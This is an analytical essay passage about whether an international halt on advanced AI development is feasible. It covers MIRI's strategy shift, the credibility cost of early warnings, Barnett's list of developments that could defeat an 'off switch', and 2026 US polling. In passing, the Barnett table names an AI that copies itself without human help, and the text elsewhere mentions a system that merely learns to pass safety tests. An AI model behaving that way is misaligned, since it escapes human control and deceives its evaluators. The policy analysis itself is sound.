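That failure didn't immediately make a halt look better. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from 2021, Yudkowsky said his grim outlook came mainly from technical rather than social difficulties. He thought that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI between three months and two years later, unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. In his 2023 article for *Time*, he asked governments to fear a war less than a violation of the halt. His view of what a halt would require had therefore changed very little, but he had become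 willing to ask for it.

Bourgon gave the organisation's reasons in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hope in public and political action. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of them more than they expected. The leaders were also surprised by how seriously politicians and the public took the danger. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

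Bourgon wrote that MIRI's policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of a technical solution from 20% to 1%, and raises their estimate of the chance of a halt from 1% to 3%, should switch to pursuing a halt but still expect it to fail. MIRI's reversal is therefore weak evidence that a halt is feasible, and better evidence that people who knew the objections well had stopped treating them as decisive.

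Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote. She thought MIRI was better suited to research, and she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from substantial regulation within one to three years. With those three years nearly over, several company leaders now support pacing and no government has imposed a halt, so her expectations look fairly accurate so far.

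A commenter criticised the decision, arguing that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to the technical problem, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure was not overwhelming evidence that the problem was too hard. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, before Einstein did without it. The same criticism applies to the history of the halt. MIRI had inferred from years of disappointing research that a technical solution was unlikely to arrive in time. Anyone who accepts that inference but dismisses the same one about a halt needs to show that people tried much harder at the research than at securing a halt. They probably did, but the number of serious attempts matters in both cases.

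### The cost of early alarms

People who repeat a warning risk losing their audience if nothing happens. The 2023 letter is the usual example. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the letter premature in hindsight and acknowledge that AI may still be some distance from justifying any policy.

The more likely an expert said a catastrophe was, the more credibility the expert should lose when it doesn't happen. Suppose a listener thinks two experts are equally likely to be right. One says that each new generation of AI models has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other says there is no danger. After five harmless generations, the listener should still give the worried expert a 44% chance of being right, because five generations in a row would usually be harmless even if each carried a 5% risk. If the worried expert had said 50%, the listener should now give that expert a 3% chance of being right.

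The 2023 letter gave no probability or date for a catastrophe, so the years since without one count only slightly against it. Yudkowsky's warning was about what a superhuman AI would do, so experience with weaker systems hardly tests it. The warnings of 2026 are easier to check because they give time frames. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Jacob Coxon, who said on resigning from Anthropic that many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. If he means only slightly more than 10%, a safe decade would be likely even if he is right.

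Most audiences don't do this arithmetic, however. They remember that somebody predicted a disaster that didn't come. People had therefore advised MIRI to save its credibility by being more diplomatic. MIRI (2024) explained in its communications strategy that it would not, because many other organisations were already taking the moderate approach, and some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. MIRI also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that a watered-down message would never persuade governments to do something as drastic as a halt. It accepted that some people might stop inviting it to meetings.

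One commenter on the strategy update saw a different risk. If MIRI based its case on the difficulty of making AI safe, and researchers then made real or apparent progress, MIRI might lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other arguments. Another commenter answered that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. That is a good rule for honest debate, but it does not solve the problem of apparent progress, because the public may be unable to distinguish a safe system from one that has merely learned to pass the tests.

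A warning can also be right before any harm appears. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI argues that governments will have no reliable sign that they are approaching a point of no return. Nobody knows how capable a model will be before its developers train it, or how many untracked chips would be too many. If governments wait for clear evidence, they may get it too late. This is a fair reply to the claim that the absence of harm proves a warning wrong. But someone could use the same argument to defend a premature warning in any year, including 1990, so it can't show by itself that now is the time to act.

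### How the option could disappear

Since 2023 MIRI has asked governments that are not ready for a halt to at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws, technical controls and procedures they would need to stop dangerous AI development quickly if they later chose to. Barnett's paper is about whether such a switch would still work by then. It assumes a plan like MIRI's draft agreement and lists 15 developments that could defeat the plan.

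| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | None | Existing chips spread too widely to find; production spreads to more places | Owners find ways to cheat the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Algorithms improve; new methods need much less computing | Developers can train across many small sites; restrictions on research fail | None |
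| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; one begins to operate and copy itself without human help | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society depends on AI or wants more of it; power becomes more divided, or the United States and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations |

The first three areas are technical and the last is political. Half of the ten technical developments are almost impossible to reverse. A better algorithm, for example, stays available once people know it. None of the political developments are that hard to reverse. There has been no halt so far mainly because governments have not wanted one, and they can change their minds. Distrust does not always rule out inspections either. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive monitoring of their nuclear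 sites despite deep mutual distrust.

Political and technical problems overlap more than the table shows, since politics often causes the technical ones. Chips spread because governments let companies sell them or fail to catch smugglers. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips, so talk of a halt could make one harder to enforce.

Training a dangerous model would be especially hard to undo. A developer may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but only a few to run it. Inspectors would therefore have to watch small computers as well as large data centers. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. The leading freely available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

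Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The draft agreement sets a limit of 16 chips. At the slowest rate, an ability that needs 16 chips now would need less than one in the third year. At the fastest rate, this would take about eight months, and a halt that didn't restrict research might fail before its members had located all their chips.

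Part of the opportunity for a halt may already have passed. Barnett says existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous, so people could keep running them. But his definition of a dangerous system includes one that can substantially help develop a more dangerous successor, and Amodei said in September that AI systems were helping to build their successors. It is hard to say whether that help is already "substantial" in Barnett's sense. If it is, inspectors would need to check what existing models are doing, and a halt would be much more intrusive than MIRI's draft intends.

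Barnett works for an organisation that wants a halt, and "act now or lose the chance" is a familiar appeal. Joy also hoped people would act before a race began. But most of the measures Barnett recommends would be useful even to someone who never wants a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities. The United States and China would share information about their data centers. The measures also have drawbacks. For example, Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power from large companies, which would make those companies more powerful.

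### What the public wants

Enforcement may be getting harder, but the idea of restraint has become much more familiar. MIRI hoped to bring strict measures into the "Overton window", the range of policies people consider acceptable to discuss. By the autumn of 2026, polling firms were asking Americans about such measures.

| Poll | When | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | September | Support the Sanders and Casar pause and ban? | 68% yes, 25% no |
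| Quinnipiac | September | What should happen to the development of powerful AI? | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
| AP-NORC | October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Common Dreams reported the Data for Progress results, which came from more than 1,300 likely voters. Support was fairly even across the parties, at 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans. The answers to Quinnipiac's question about pace come from El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and the AP-NORC results come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

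In one poll, 68% of voters supported a bill that included a halt, but in a Quinnipiac poll fewer than a third chose a pause when they could also choose a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most likely, many people prefer a slowdown but would accept a pause if it were the only proposal on offer. If everyone who chose a pause in the Quinnipiac poll would support the bill, about four in five of those who chose a slowdown would also have to back it to reach 68%. The comparison is rough because the two firms asked different groups of people.

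Polls don't suggest that the warnings of 2023 exhausted the public's patience. Roussel and colleagues cite polls from that year in which about 60% supported the six-month pause and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The questions differ, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. It is also unclear whether repeating the proposal changed anyone's mind. MIRI itself credits much of the shift in 2023 to ChatGPT and to public statements by Hinton and Bengio.

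Public support has not yet changed government policy. On 29 September Trump met the heads of leading AI companies at the White House and announced that they would regulate themselves, as 최 reported in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The measures included independent evaluations of models but no new binding rules. A Quinnipiac poll of 1,202 adults, published the next day, found that 81% put safety ahead of innovation, but 69% also thought it important to compete with China. A politician could therefore cite the poll to defend either slowing AI development or racing to stay ahead.

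None of these questions measured how much people would give up for a halt, or whether they would vote against a politician who opposed one. Barnett expects people to become less willing to restrain AI as they rely on it more. The polls show no sign of that yet, but nobody has asked Americans to go without a more capable model they badly want.

Growing political support might therefore not make a halt more likely to succeed, because governments' technical ability to enforce one could shrink at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that governments choose a halt this year and a 60% chance that they could enforce it. The chance of a successful halt is then 6%. If, some years later, the chance that they choose one has risen to 40% but the chance that they could enforce it has fallen to 10%, the chance of success is only 4%.

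Forecasts are much harder to find than polls, and nobody seems to have published a careful estimate of how likely a halt is. A useful estimate would have to specify who stops, what they stop and for how long. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the United States and China will both ban training above a stated number of operations before 2030 and keep the ban for at least six months. They could separately estimate the chance that either country would detect a violation. Without such forecasts, the example's starting figure of 30% is only a guess, as any other figure would be.
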